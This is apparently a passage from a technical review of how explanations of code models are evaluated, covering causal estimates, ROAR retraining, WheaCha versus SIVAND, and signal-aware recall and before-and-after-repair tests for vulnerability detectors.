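| Bugs in the code | 0.73, 0.23, 0.67 | −0.0003, −0.00002, −0.0002 |
| Comments in the code | 0.18, 0.22, 0.25 | 0.0023, 0.00003, 0.0026 |
| Small differences between equivalent methods | 0.45, 0.60, 0.45 | 0.63, 0.87, 0.56 |
| Larger differences between equivalent methods | −0.06, 0.14, −0.14 | −0.10, 0.11, −0.27 |

For the last two rows, the researchers took pairs of methods that do the same job and related the edit distance between the two methods in each pair to the difference in their cross-entropy. "Small" differences are those in names, constants, types, comments and layout.

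Palacio and colleagues conclude that bugs don't affect how well the models predict code, and that confounders explain the strong association between the two. They point to the number of subwords, which had a correlation of 0.87 with the recurrent network's cross-entropy. The near-zero effect is plausible, since a bug is often only a few tokens in an otherwise ordinary method. Their explanation for the association is less plausible, because a confounder has to differ between the groups, and the two groups here are buggy methods and their repaired versions, which should have similar lengths.

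A simpler explanation is that the two measures capture different things. For bugs and comments, the association is a Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap, while the treatment effect is a difference between averages. The researchers computed the distance on averages of repeated random samples, which cluster more tightly as the samples grow. Two tight clusters can be completely separate even when their centres are very close, so a large distance and a tiny effect can occur together without any confounding.

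The estimated effect of small differences between equivalent methods depends heavily on the estimation technique. The effects in the table come from adjusting for confounders. When Palacio and colleagues instead used the number of subwords as an instrumental variable, one that influences the outcome only through the treatment, the effects fell to between 0.0008 and 0.0018. Given this gap and a data set of only 666 methods, it would be unwise to rely on either estimate.

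To try to refute an estimate, the researchers add a random confounder or drop part of the data, which should leave the effect unchanged, and replace the treatment with random values, which should reduce it to zero. They also add an artificial hidden confounder to see how sensitive the estimate is. The estimates for comments failed these tests. For example, adding a random confounder cut the recurrent network's effect from 0.0023 to 0.0011. The estimates for bugs passed, but an effect already close to zero easily passes the test with random treatment values. None of these tests would detect a real confounder missing from the researchers' diagram.

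For CodeBERT, the researchers edited the input directly by hiding all tokens that belonged to one type of syntax-tree node, such as `if` statements. They compared the result with hiding the same number of random tokens. Hiding random tokens reduced CodeBERT's performance more, which they take as a sign that the model doesn't fully capture the syntax tree. The result could equally suggest that CodeBERT knows the grammar well, because such a model should find it easier to restore a missing keyword or bracket than a random name.

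### What editing the same program solves

If a researcher adds the feature to every program in the worked example, each program is compared with its own edited version. The original and edited groups then have the same share of long programs, and both average 0.6 without any adjustment. The groups also match on every other property that the edit doesn't change, including properties nobody measured.

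Gupta, Bhatt and Jana (2025), in *CodeSCM*, combine this with the vocabulary of do-code. They edit prompts for code generation and measure the change in the share of correct programs. The total effect of a part of the prompt is the drop when they remove it or make it neutral, and the direct effect is the drop when they change its form but keep its meaning. GPT-4 Turbo solved 81.7% of the problems in an extended version of HumanEval. Removing the description lowered this by 42.1 percentage points, replacing the function's name with `func` lowered it by 18.9, and adding dead code lowered it by only 1.2.

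In a second collection, based on MBPP, the name mattered more than the description, with drops of 42.9 and 19.1 points respectively. Gupta and colleagues see signs of memorisation, because the name could help the model recall a published solution. But the descriptions in that collection are short, and a name such as `noprofit_noloss` also describes part of the task, so the model may instead have needed that information.

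They say that their analysis leaves out confounders. This matters less than it would for do-code, since each prompt is compared with an edited version of itself. But they do have to assume that a meaning-preserving edit doesn't change how well the model understands the code, so that any drop in performance comes from relying on superficial patterns. They don't check this inside the model. Extra code might also make the task harder to follow, as it can for a person.

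Editing also assumes that the edit changes only the feature in question. Dead code makes a program longer, so in the worked example it could turn a short program into a long one and lower the score through length alone. Adding a comment with the same number of tokens would help separate the effect of length from that of dead code, provided the comment's content doesn't affect the score.

As with removals, the change in output must exceed the model's ordinary variation. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) ran each of seven models ten times on every original bug and ten times on every transformed one, each in a separate session, and compared the success rates.

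Finally, an average covers only the programs that the mutation can be applied to. Hooda and colleagues could rename variables in 724 of the easier solutions, but could flip an `if` statement in only 103 and break a def-use chain in only 22. Programs with a suitable `if` statement may be harder than the rest, so part of the difference between two mutations' averages can come from the programs. A fair comparison would use only programs that both mutations can be applied to.

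## Checking whether altered programs are fair inputs

All the methods so far use a model's answer to an altered program to explain its answer to the original. This assumes that the model handles both programs the same way, which may be wrong if the altered program is out of distribution, meaning unlike the programs in the training data. Deleting a line removes information, but it can also leave code that no programmer would write. If the output then changes, the cause could be the missing information or the unnatural code.

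In the `await 5` example from Cito and colleagues, replacing the return value removes the slowdown warning, although that value did not cause the warning. We know this only because the example puts the true cause in the call to `genHandle`. A developer who saw a real warning disappear this way couldn't tell whether the return value had caused it.

### How much strangeness alone can do

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested an image recognition network that classified 76.68% of ordinary test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and missing information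 explains at most 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost.

A changed output is more open to doubt than an unchanged one, at least when the model has many possible outputs. code2vec chooses among a huge number of names, so a strange fragment is unlikely to yield `onCreate` by accident. But a vulnerability detector has only two possible outputs, and if it classifies everything unfamiliar as safe, a reducer can shrink any safe function to a few meaningless tokens without changing the prediction. Necessity tests and attribution scores rely on changed outputs, so they are open to doubt even when the model has many possible outputs.

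Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance*, disagree with the usual statement of the problem. They argue that when a particular trained model's output changes, the change to the input is clearly the cause, and that asking what the model would have done if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model. Their own objection is that a model's reaction to unfamiliar input depends on accidents, such as the random starting values of its parameters.

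Suppose someone trains a model to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains each answer by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation then depends on the model's answer to a lone mask token, which never occurred in that training. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but these explanations partly reflect chance. One way to test for this is to retrain the model from a different random start and see whether the explanations change.

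### ROAR and the different model

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It compares explanation methods with each other:

1. Use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
2. Replace the top 10% with a constant colour, and make further copies of the data with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each copy and measure their accuracy on test images altered in the same way.
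4. Compare the drop in accuracy with the drop for a random ranking.

A good method should cause a steeper drop than random choice, but most of the methods tested did not. The procedure takes a lot of computation because it trains five networks on each of 540 altered data sets, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

The main objection, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained networks are not the one that needed explaining. Suppose that code2vec names methods `onCreate` only because of a call to `onCreate` in the body. If a researcher deletes this call from all the data and retrains, the new model may learn to use `setContentView` instead, and accuracy will hardly drop. The call would then seem unimportant, although the original model used nothing else. Similarly, according to *GANMEX* (2020), ROAR measures how well an explanation method finds the key features of the dataset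 more than those of one particular model.

Hooker and colleagues' own test of ROAR on artificial data illustrates this objection better than they intended. Each example has 16 features, and the label depends on whether a hidden number z is positive:

xᵢ = aᵢz/10 + dᵢη + εᵢ/10

Only the first four values of a are non-zero, so only four features depend on z, while the noise η affects all 16. Hooker and colleagues delete features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve that don't depend on z. Accuracy falls quickly without retraining, which they regard as a false alarm, but with retraining it holds steady until only the four informative features are left.

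But η can be estimated from the twelve features, and a least-squares model uses them to subtract it. The weight of feature i is proportional to aᵢ − dᵢ(a·d)/(0.01 + d·d), which is generally not zero for the twelve, so the original model did rely on them. The test without retraining correctly showed this reliance, and ROAR correctly identified where the information on z lies.

A good ROAR score can also come from an explanation that contains no information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs. Accuracy after retraining was 70.99% when they removed scattered random pixels, but 28.15% when they removed one random rectangle. Blurring an explanation, which can't add information about the model, improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A similar test on code might favour methods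 that highlight blocks of adjacent lines.

### WheaCha's retraining experiment

Wang and colleagues adapted ROAR to test whether their own explanations would change after retraining. WheaCha and SIVAND both run the model on fragments unlike the programs it was trained on, so the researchers added such fragments to the training data, retrained the models and compared the explanations from before and after.

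To make the fragments, they ran the first stage of WheaCha on the training programs, which left a few statements of each. They then randomly deleted or replaced expressions in these statements, so the results looked like the candidates in WheaCha's second stage. Each fragment provisionally kept the label of the program it came from.

To confirm the labels, the researchers then recruited 458 students of mathematics, physics, chemistry, electronic engineering and computer science, all with at least a year of programming experience, and hired 84 professional developers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw `mItems.add()` with the label addItem as an example of a good match. Two people judged by intuition whether each fragment's label suited it, and the fragment kept its label only if both accepted it. Rejected fragments got a new label that did not occur in the original training data.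 For each approved fragment, the researchers also added a randomly chosen rejected one.

The added fragments amounted to between 36% and 59% of the original training sets. Including those added for validation, there were about 1.94 million fragments, which means each person made an average of at least 7,000 judgements and can't have thought about each one for long. The researchers left out the largest Java collection because it would have required too much labelling.

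The retrained models were slightly more accurate than the originals. In the table, "identical" means a test program had the same explanation before and after retraining. "Related" means the two explanations came from the same code fragment but differed in their expressions, and "distinct" means they were entirely different.

| Model and data | WheaCha: identical | Related | Distinct | SIVAND: identical | Related | Distinct |
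|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec, Java-small | 92.5% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 46.2% | 23.9% | 29.9% |
| code2vec, Java-med | 96.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 37.8% | 30.8% | 31.4% |
| seq-GNN, Java-small | 94.8% | 2.1% | 3.1% | 44.9% | 32.5% | 22.6% |
| seq-GNN, Java-med | 97.3% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 41.2% | 29.5% | 29.3% |
| GGNN, C# | 93.9% | 4.3% | 1.8% | 38.4% | 26.4% | 35.2% |
| CodeBERT, Java | 96.5% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 41.9% | 36.7% | 21.4% |

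Because WheaCha's explanations rarely changed, Wang and colleagues conclude that these explanations are what the models use with or without the distribution shift, and that retraining didn't fundamentally alter the models. They call it a fundamental flaw that SIVAND's explanations changed often.

### Does stability prove the point?

The first conclusion is only partly justified, because the added programs came from WheaCha's own procedure. Training on `mItems.add()` with the label `addItem` teaches a model that such a fragment is sufficient for the name. If the original model had reached that answer by accident, retraining would have taught it to give the answer consistently. However, the rejected fragments support WheaCha, because the explanations stayed the same even after the models learned to give a different answer to this code, which people had found unconvincing.

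Retraining also seems to have covered only one of WheaCha's two tests. The added programs were small fragments like those in the sufficiency test. The necessity test runs the model on the original program with part of it removed, and the researchers don't mention adding programs of that kind.

Stability is also a weak standard, because a method that always returned a program's first statement would give identical explanations in 100% of cases and explain nothing. WheaCha's explanations also had to pass both tests on both models, so most of them are unlikely to be accidents of one training run. But the two models share their design and most of their training data, so they could also share a peculiar reaction to incomplete code.

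The comparison with SIVAND is even less convincing, because SIVAND's results can change for harmless reasons. WheaCha looks for the shortest suitable part, while SIVAND uses delta debugging, whose result also depends on the order of the tests. If retraining changes the model's prediction for a single early candidate, the search can end at a different fragment even though the old one is still sufficient. A fairer test would run the retrained model on the old fragment and check whether the prediction holds.

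A longer explanation also has more tokens that could change. If each token has a 1% chance of changing, independently of the others, an explanation of 7 tokens stays identical in 93% of cases, and one of 29 tokens does so in 75%. SIVAND's explanations of code2vec averaged about 29 tokens in its developers' experiments. Length could therefore explain part of the gap, though not all of it.

The experiment's main shortcoming is that it lacks a control. Wang and colleagues don't describe retraining a model on the original data alone with a new random start. If SIVAND's explanations changed just as much in that case, the cause would be their sensitivity to training in general, which is also a weakness, rather than the distribution shift.

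SIVAND's developers don't appear to have published a direct reply. Rabin and colleagues argued in their 2021 paper that unnatural inputs are much less of a concern for code than for ordinary language, because many tokens can be removed "with little consequence". But a model that stays confident on broken code may just be overconfident on unfamiliar input. Their later tree-based reducer avoids invalid syntax, but code can be unnatural in other ways.

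### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to accept only code that parses or compiles, but this rejects most of the candidates from a token-level search like SIVAND's. Valid code can still be strange, such as `await 5`, and the explanation has to keep brackets and declarations that the model may not need. Requiring compilation is stricter than requiring parsing, because deleting a variable's declaration then means deleting every use of it, so the researcher can't test the declaration and its uses separately.

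Another option is to choose a better way to remove tokens. Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from ordinary text in five ways and measured how much accuracy fell. Replacing tokens with the mask token and blocking the model's attention to them worked best, but blocking attention requires white-box access. Plain deletion, which most code tools use, was up to 4.7 points worse than the best method.

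A language model can fill the gap with plausible code instead, as in the counterfactual search at Facebook, but this is slow. The model can also put the deleted name back, since the name often occurs elsewhere in the program, and this hides the effect of removing it. The new code can also introduce a clue that favours another answer.

Averaging over several fillers makes the result depend less on any one of them, but 20 fillers require 20 times as many runs. In Hase and colleagues' comparison, averaging over a language model's suggestions was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. They interpret lower accuracy as a sign of stranger input, but fluent fillers may instead lower accuracy by changing what the sentence means. The same could happen with code.

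Retraining can also produce a model that is easier to explain. During training, Hase and colleagues add an incomplete copy of every input that keeps the label and 5% to 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised it by up to 22.9 points on incomplete inputs. Unlike ROAR, it produces a single model that people can both use and explain. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) go further by training the network to supply a small sufficient part of the input with each prediction.

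Hase and colleagues searched for the tokens whose removal lowers the model's confidence most. With a simple random search, the drops were smaller for the specially trained models on every dataset, by up to 24 points. Ordinary models had therefore made the removed tokens look more important than they were, which supports the earlier suspicion about changed outputs. The corresponding scores for sufficient parts changed little on most datasets, but worsened by 17 points on one.

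With code, this kind of training can teach the detector something false. If the deleted tokens contained a function's only flaw, the incomplete copy is no longer vulnerable, so the old label is wrong. Wang and colleagues avoided this by asking people, at enormous expense.

If the original model has to stay as it is, a researcher can train helper models. *Robin* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains one network to pick the ten most important features of a program and two others to classify programs, one from the chosen features and one from the rest. In a test on a classifier that identifies a program's author, the helper given only the ten features matched the classifier's original prediction for 92.65% of programs, while the classifier itself, given the same features, did so for only 13.73%.

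Li and colleagues use the helper's figure to avoid the distribution problem, but such a large gap could also mean that the helper learned a different way to recognise authors. Because the selecting network sees the whole program, its choice of features can itself reveal the answer. However, once trained, the tool takes 1.7 milliseconds per program, compared with 62 seconds for LIME.

| Remedy | Main cost | Bias it can add |
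|---|---|---|
| Accept only valid code | Many rejected candidates | Keeps code that only the grammar needs |
| Use a mask token or block attention | Almost none, if the model allows it | The blank may still be unfamiliar |
| Fill gaps with a language model | Seconds to minutes per program | Restores the deleted clue or adds another |
| Average over several fillers | One run for each filler | Mixes programs with different meanings |
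| Retrain to compare methods (ROAR) | Thousands of training runs | Describes new models and rewards removing whole blocks |
| Train on incomplete inputs | About twice as many training inputs | Wrong labels if the deletion changed the true answer |
| Train helper models | Extra networks for each classifier | The helpers may use other clues |

None of the last three is practical for most people who want to explain one prediction. They would do better to try two quick ways of removing the same code. If both give the same result, the blank itself is less likely to be the cause.

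### Large models and broken code

Large language models are trained on data that includes code fragments, unfinished functions and programs with errors, so a missing line should disrupt their predictions less than it disrupted code2vec's. The closest evidence is Hase and colleagues' finding that models trained on incomplete inputs handled them much better, and that the choice of what replaced the removed tokens then hardly mattered. But those were small models for ordinary text, and their training used the same kind of deletion as the test. The code that people left unfinished in a large model's training data doesn't look like a program with every third token missing.

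Familiarity with broken code can also create a problem, because a model may respond to the error that an edit introduces. In the experiments by Khatib and colleagues, GPT-5.2 often detected a mutation and labelled it a bug. A model that reviews code may likewise respond to a deletion by reporting an undefined variable. The input is familiar to the model as an example of faulty code, but the changed output doesn't show that the deleted line mattered for the original answer.

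### Checks before trusting an explanation

- Read a sample of the altered programs and report how many parse or compile.
- Run the model on an empty program and on nonsense. If it gives the prediction under study, a reduced program with that prediction means little.
- Delete random code of the same size and shape. If this changes the output about as often as deleting the supposedly important part, the explanation has no support.
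- Repeat the test with a second kind of removal or replacement.
- If the model writes text, check whether it comments on the damage instead of doing the task.
- If retraining is possible, train one copy on the original data with a new random start and another on data that includes altered programs. Then run both on the old explanation, instead of only comparing it with a new one.

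## Checking whether a vulnerability detector relies on the vulnerability

A vulnerability has a location in the code, usually shown by the repair, so an explanation of a detector's output can be checked against it. Most tasks have no such reference. For example, nobody can say which tokens code2vec ought to use when it names a method. If a detector flags a function because of a vulnerability, it should stop flagging the function once the vulnerability is removed.

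### Shrinking a vulnerable function

Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, turned this idea into a test called P2IM. It has four steps:

1. Take a function that the detector correctly flags as vulnerable.
2. Shrink it token by token with ddmin. A smaller version passes if it compiles, the detector still flags it, and it contains either the original bug or no bug at all.
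3. Stop when the function is 1-minimal under these conditions.
4. Check whether the final version still contains the original bug.

The rule about bugs in step 2 keeps the test fair, because a deletion can create a new bug that the detector would be right to flag. The researchers looked for bugs with Infer, a static analyser (a tool that searches code for bugs without running it). When Infer's result for the original function didn't match the dataset, they instead checked whether part of the buggy line was still there.

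One example comes from Juliet, a collection of artificial programs for testing static analysers. The function reserves 10 slots for the array `data` and 11 for the array `source`, then copies the characters from `source` to `data` in a loop with the line `data[i] = source[i];`. The last copy writes past the end of `data`. A network with an F1 score of 97 correctly flags the function. P2IM then deletes the copying line and leaves an empty loop, `for (;;)`. Both arrays keep their sizes. Nothing can overflow any more, but the network still reports a vulnerability.

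The reduced function has a defect of its own, because the empty loop never ends. Step 2 should have ruled this out, but Infer evidently didn't report the loop. The network was probably not reacting to the loop, but the example shows how much the test depends on the bug-finding tool.

### Signal-aware recall

Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that a detector flags. Suneja and colleagues split the flagged ones into TP′, whose reduced versions still contain the bug, and FN′, whose reduced versions don't. With FN for the vulnerable functions that the detector missed from the start, signal-aware recall is

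SAR = TP′ / (TP′ + FN′ + FN)

Suppose a detector flags 90 out of 100 vulnerable functions, so its recall is 90%. If 54 of the 90 reduced versions still contain the bug and 36 don't, its signal-aware recall is 54 / (54 + 36 + 10), or 54%.

The researchers tested a convolutional network (CNN, a design borrowed from image recognition), a recurrent network (RNN) and a graph network (GNN). They used Juliet, a set of generated C programs called s-bAbI that contains only buffer overflows, and 6,728 functions from five open-source projects on GitHub. The last column is signal-aware recall divided by recall:

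| Data | Network | Recall | Signal-aware recall | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | CNN | 95.4% | 58.4% | 61% |
| s-bAbI | RNN | 95.9% | 59.6% | 62% |
| s-bAbI | GNN | 99.7% | 62.7% | 63% |
| Juliet | CNN | 99.9% | 77.0% | 77% |
| Juliet | RNN | 98.6% | 76.0% | 77% |
| Juliet | GNN | 99.9% | 76.8% | 77% |
| GitHub | CNN | 54.9% | 46.2% | 84% |
| GitHub | RNN | 61.8% | 52.4% | 85% |
| GitHub | GNN | 69.8% | 60.8% | 87% |

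The networks look almost perfect on the artificial programs, but they still make between 23% and 39% of their correct detections when the code no longer contains the bug. The ratios are better on real code, but the detectors are less accurate there, classifying only 57% to 60% of the GitHub functions correctly.

On s-bAbI and Juliet, the bug also survived reduction in largely the same functions for all three networks, with an overlap above 90%, compared with 49% on GitHub code. Suneja and colleagues suspect that all three networks had learned the same quirks of the artificial data. The search may also explain some of the overlap, because a bug that can't be removed without breaking compilation stays in the reduced program whichever network is being tested.

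### Why it is an upper bound

The search may stop at a 1-minimal version that contains the bug without trying a different fragment that has no bug and would still get flagged. The measure then wrongly counts the detector as relying on the bug, so Suneja and colleagues call it an upper bound. Functions that can't be shrunk probably inflate the measure further, because they still contain their bugs. For the CNN on Juliet, 534 of the 3,775 correctly flagged functions couldn't be shrunk. Of these, 476 needed Windows files and wouldn't compile on the researchers' Linux machines.

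The bound holds for the strict measure of how often the detector would flag no bug-free fragment of a function, but not for the share of functions in which the bug has any influence. Suppose a detector flags any function that contains a flaw or a suspicious name, like rule 1 in the toy case. P2IM may delete the flaw and keep the name. The function then counts against the detector, even though the flaw alone would also have triggered the flag.

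The bug checker can change the result even more than the search. A follow-up paper, *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection* (Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021), reports on a graph network with a recall of 99.9% on Juliet. Its signal-aware recall was 48.4% with the original combination of Infer and line matching, but 12.8% with Infer alone. In one reduced program, the line `memcpy(data, source, 10*sizeof(int));` had lost the word `memcpy`. The remaining code copies nothing, but line matching counts it as the bug because most of the line is still there.

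Some of the gap may come from the choice of functions, since the stricter figure covers only those where Infer had detected the original bug. Even the 48.4% is far below the 76.8% in the table, which is for the same kind of network and the same checker but a smaller selection of Juliet functions. Signal-aware recall can therefore be used to compare detectors on the same functions with the same checker, but a single figure is hard to interpret.

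### Comparing influential lines with flawed lines

A localization test compares the lines that an explanation method ranks as important with the lines known to be flawed. It needs no bug checker. *Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to ten explanation methods and seven detectors. For one detector, GNNExplainer's explanations had fidelity scores between 74% and 92%, which suggests that they matched what the detector used. Yet they covered between 7% and 64% of the lines that trigger the flaw. That can happen if the detector relies on other lines.

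Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, condense the comparison into one number. They give each line l a relevance r(l) between 0 and 1, which they compute from the network's attention weights or gradients, and set g(l) to 1 for flawed lines and 0 for all others. The alignment is

DA = Σ min(r(l), g(l)) / Σ max(r(l), g(l))

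The score is 1 if the flawed lines have full relevance and all other lines have none. A vulnerable function that the detector misses scores 0.

Pintore and colleagues trained three kinds of transformer on three datasets and tested them all on BigVul, a collection of real C and C++ functions. Two of the transformers trained on BigVul reached F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.93, but their alignment was only 0.08 to 0.12. The researchers conclude that lines without the flaw determine most of the predictions.

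The low alignment scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a function has ten lines and one is flawed. If the flawed line has a relevance of 1 and the others 0.5 each, the alignment is only 1 / 5.5 = 0.18, even though the flawed line ranks first. If all ten lines have a relevance of 0.5, the alignment is 0.09. An average near 0.1 could therefore mean that relevance is spread across many lines, and the rank of the flawed line would be more informative. The test also includes 426 functions that were too long for the networks to process in full, so some flaws may have been outside the part they processed.

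The networks trained on another dataset, Devign, make the measure look even less sensitive. Their F1 scores on BigVul were 0.10 to 0.13, about what a detector would get by flagging every function. But their alignment, 0.09 to 0.14, was no worse than that of the best detectors.

In one function, the flaw is a call to `strcpy`, which copies a string without checking its length. A CodeBERT model trained on Devign flagged the function but gave high relevance to a harmless `memcpy` a few lines later. Among the 10,018 vulnerable functions in Devign, `memcpy` appears in 766 and `strcpy` in only 36, and Pintore and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate `memcpy` with danger. Supporting this explanation would also require knowing how often `memcpy` appears in Devign's safe functions. A more direct check would be to delete the `memcpy` line and see whether the model still flags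 the function.

### Indirect signs of danger

A detector that ignores the flawed line may still be using relevant evidence. In the Juliet example, the reduced function kept a 10-slot array next to an 11-slot one. A human reviewer would look closely at that mismatch, and a detector that flags every such mismatch might often be right, but P2IM counts it as missing the bug.

Function length is an even less direct sign of a vulnerability. In *Mitigating fix reversal*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) divided the training functions of PrimeVul, a dataset of real C and C++ code, into five groups of about equal size by length. Only 0.27% of the functions in the shortest group were vulnerable, compared with 9.38% in the longest. Ranking functions from longest to shortest puts a random vulnerable function above a random safe one 81% of the time. Ranking them with a CodeBERT model trained to detect vulnerabilities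 does so 84% of the time.

Such signs are fine for deciding which functions to inspect first, but they fail when a programmer repairs the function and the sign stays. If the repair adds a bounds check and leaves both array sizes alone, a detector that relies on the mismatch will keep flagging the function. A detector that relies on length may score the function as more dangerous than before, because the check made it longer. Testing a detector on the function before and after the repair distinguishes reliance on the flaw from reliance on most of the signs that accompany it.

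### Before and after the repair

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, gave such pairs to 68 language models. A model got a pair right if it flagged the vulnerable version and cleared the repaired one. The researchers asked about each version three times and took the majority answer. The table shows four of the models on 1,000 pairs, with two imaginary detectors for comparison:

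| Detector | Pair correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 0.52 |
| Flags everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Tosses a coin | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |

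GPT-5.2 has the best F1 score of the four models, but a detector that flagged everything would score almost the same. A detector that flags each version at random with probability p gets a fraction p(1 − p) of the pairs right and reverses the same fraction, so Cichoń and Dmitruk subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones. The difference is 21.7 percentage points for Grok 4.3, 15.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 9.2 for GPT-5.2, so these models respond to the repair, but rarely. For 37 of the 68 models, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Almost all the models gave both versions the same answer more often than independent guesses would, so their answers depended heavily on the code that the versions share.

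Some of these pairs may be impossible to judge, because a function can be safe or unsafe depending on the code that calls it, and nobody measured how well people judge them. The models also had only one prompt and one function at a time, and stronger models have appeared since. A model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Beyond True or False* (2026) examines the explanations as well and reports that fewer than 30% of responses reason correctly about both versions.

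Bian and colleagues used an easier test, in which a detector only has to assign a higher vulnerability probability to the original function than to its repaired version. Random guessing would rank 50% of pairs correctly. On 564 PrimeVul pairs, four small trained detectors ranked 41.9% to 45.6% correctly, so they more often gave the repaired version the higher probability. CodeBERT ranked only 25.8% of pairs correctly when the repair made the function more than 15% longer.

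To find out whether length was the cause, the researchers inserted unrelated comments, taken from other functions, at the place of the repair. This is a meaning-preserving change, so it shouldn't affect the verdict. They used 133 pairs in which the repair had lengthened the function. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly:

| Detector | No comments | Vulnerable version padded to equal length | Vulnerable version padded until longer | Both versions padded |
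|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 12 | 83 | 91 | 20 |
| UniXcoder | 28 | 49 | 59 | 33 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 22 | 56 | 70 | 30 |
| CodeT5 | 19 | 77 | 89 | 23 |

The last column is a control in which both versions have comments, so their difference in length is unchanged. The rankings stay poor. The words in the comments also matter. When the comments consisted only of hyphens, CodeBERT reached 28% at equal length instead of 83%, and GraphCodeBERT stayed at 24%. Length is probably a major cause of the poor rankings for CodeBERT and CodeT5, but the evidence for GraphCodeBERT is much weaker.

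### Training on pairs

If detectors ignore repairs, an obvious remedy is to train them on both versions. Bian and colleagues add a penalty for each pair:

log(1 + exp(f(repaired) − f(vulnerable)))

Here f is the detector's score before it becomes a probability. The penalty is 0.69 if both versions score the same, 0.13 if the vulnerable one scores 2 higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. The method, CFVul, also reads long functions in overlapping pieces and averages its predictions over 32 fixed lengths, so that a function's actual length has less influence.

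CFVul raised CodeBERT's share of correctly ranked pairs from 41.9% to 59.4% but lowered its F1 score from 0.225 to 0.193. It mostly reduced the model's reliance on length. Adding comments to the vulnerable version raised that version's score in about 98% of the 133 pairs with CodeBERT alone and in 74% with CFVul. When both versions were the same length, CFVul ranked 80% of pairs correctly, compared with 83% for CodeBERT alone, so it hadn't become better at recognising the repair itself.

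Training on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions can also teach a detector what repairs look like. On BigVul, CodeBERT ranked 60.2% of pairs correctly when the training data included repaired functions as safe examples, and 47.8% when it didn't. For repairs that added more than 15% to the function's length, the figures were 82% and 51%. The detector may have learned that certain added checks make code safe, or only that code with such checks tends to be labelled safe. Bian and colleagues didn't test edits that resemble a repair but leave the flaw in place. Cheng and colleagues repaired vulnerable functions by hand, and detectors still flagged many of the repaired versions. The detectors raised fewer false alarms on the original programmers' repairs, which suggests that they had learned the style of the repairs in their data.

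In their follow-up, Suneja and colleagues shrank the training programs with delta debugging, used Infer to label each smaller version as buggy or safe, and added these versions to the training data. On Juliet, this raised signal-aware recall from 12.8% to 61.8% without lowering ordinary recall. However, the test also shrinks programs and checks them with Infer, so the network had been trained on the same kind of fragment. On real code, the ratio of signal-aware recall to recall improved by only 13%.

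The largest reported gains come from *VISION*, which trains a graph network on pairs of functions that GPT-4o-mini created by adding or removing a flaw. All the flaws are missing checks on input. The network got 4.5% of the test pairs right when trained only on original functions, and 95.8% when trained on equal parts of original and edited functions.

A simpler explanation for this jump is that the detector may have learned to recognise GPT-4o-mini's edits. GPT-4o-mini wrote 13,349 of the 13,778 vulnerable functions, and 13,349 of the safe functions are originals. If the test pairs have the same proportions, a detector that only recognised these edits would get 96.9% of the pairs right and reverse the other 3.1%. The network trained on equal parts came very close to this pattern, reversing 3.8% of the pairs and giving both versions the same answer in only 0.4%. A network trained on 60% originals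 got 93.7% right and reversed none, so it can't have relied on recognising the edits alone.

The edits are also easy to recognise. In one example, GPT-4o-mini adds a parameter called `user_input` and passes it on unchecked. The network could learn to treat the name `user_input` as a sign of a vulnerability. Renaming the parameter throughout the test functions would show whether it had.

*VISION* contains some evidence that training on pairs changed what the network relies on. In a function that uses an unchecked number to look up an entry in a table, the network trained only on originals relied mainly on `EPERM`, a standard error code unrelated to the flaw. After training on pairs, it relied much more on the table lookup. But this is a single function, and GPT-4o-mini wrote its flaw. The evidence would be more convincing if programmers had written both the flaws and the repairs, in projects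 the network had never seen.

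## Comparing explanations from different methods

Researchers can check an explanation of a vulnerability detector's prediction against the lines that programmers repaired. For most other predictions, nobody knows the right explanation, so researchers compare methods with each other, test how the model responds to the selected code, or ask programmers. The best method often differs between these comparisons, and small choices in the setup can determine the result.

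### Setting up a fair comparison

Every method should work under the same conditions:

1. Explain the same trained model on the same programs, and choose the programs before running any method. Chu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues explained only correct detections. That makes sense for locating flaws, but it leaves out false alarms.
2. Convert all explanations to the same unit. code2vec attaches its attention weights to paths through the syntax tree, so Rabin and colleagues had to collect the tokens on the strongest paths before they could compare them with a reduced program.
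3. Select the same number of tokens or lines with each method.
4. Allow each method the same number of model runs.
5. Remove code in the same way when scoring the results.
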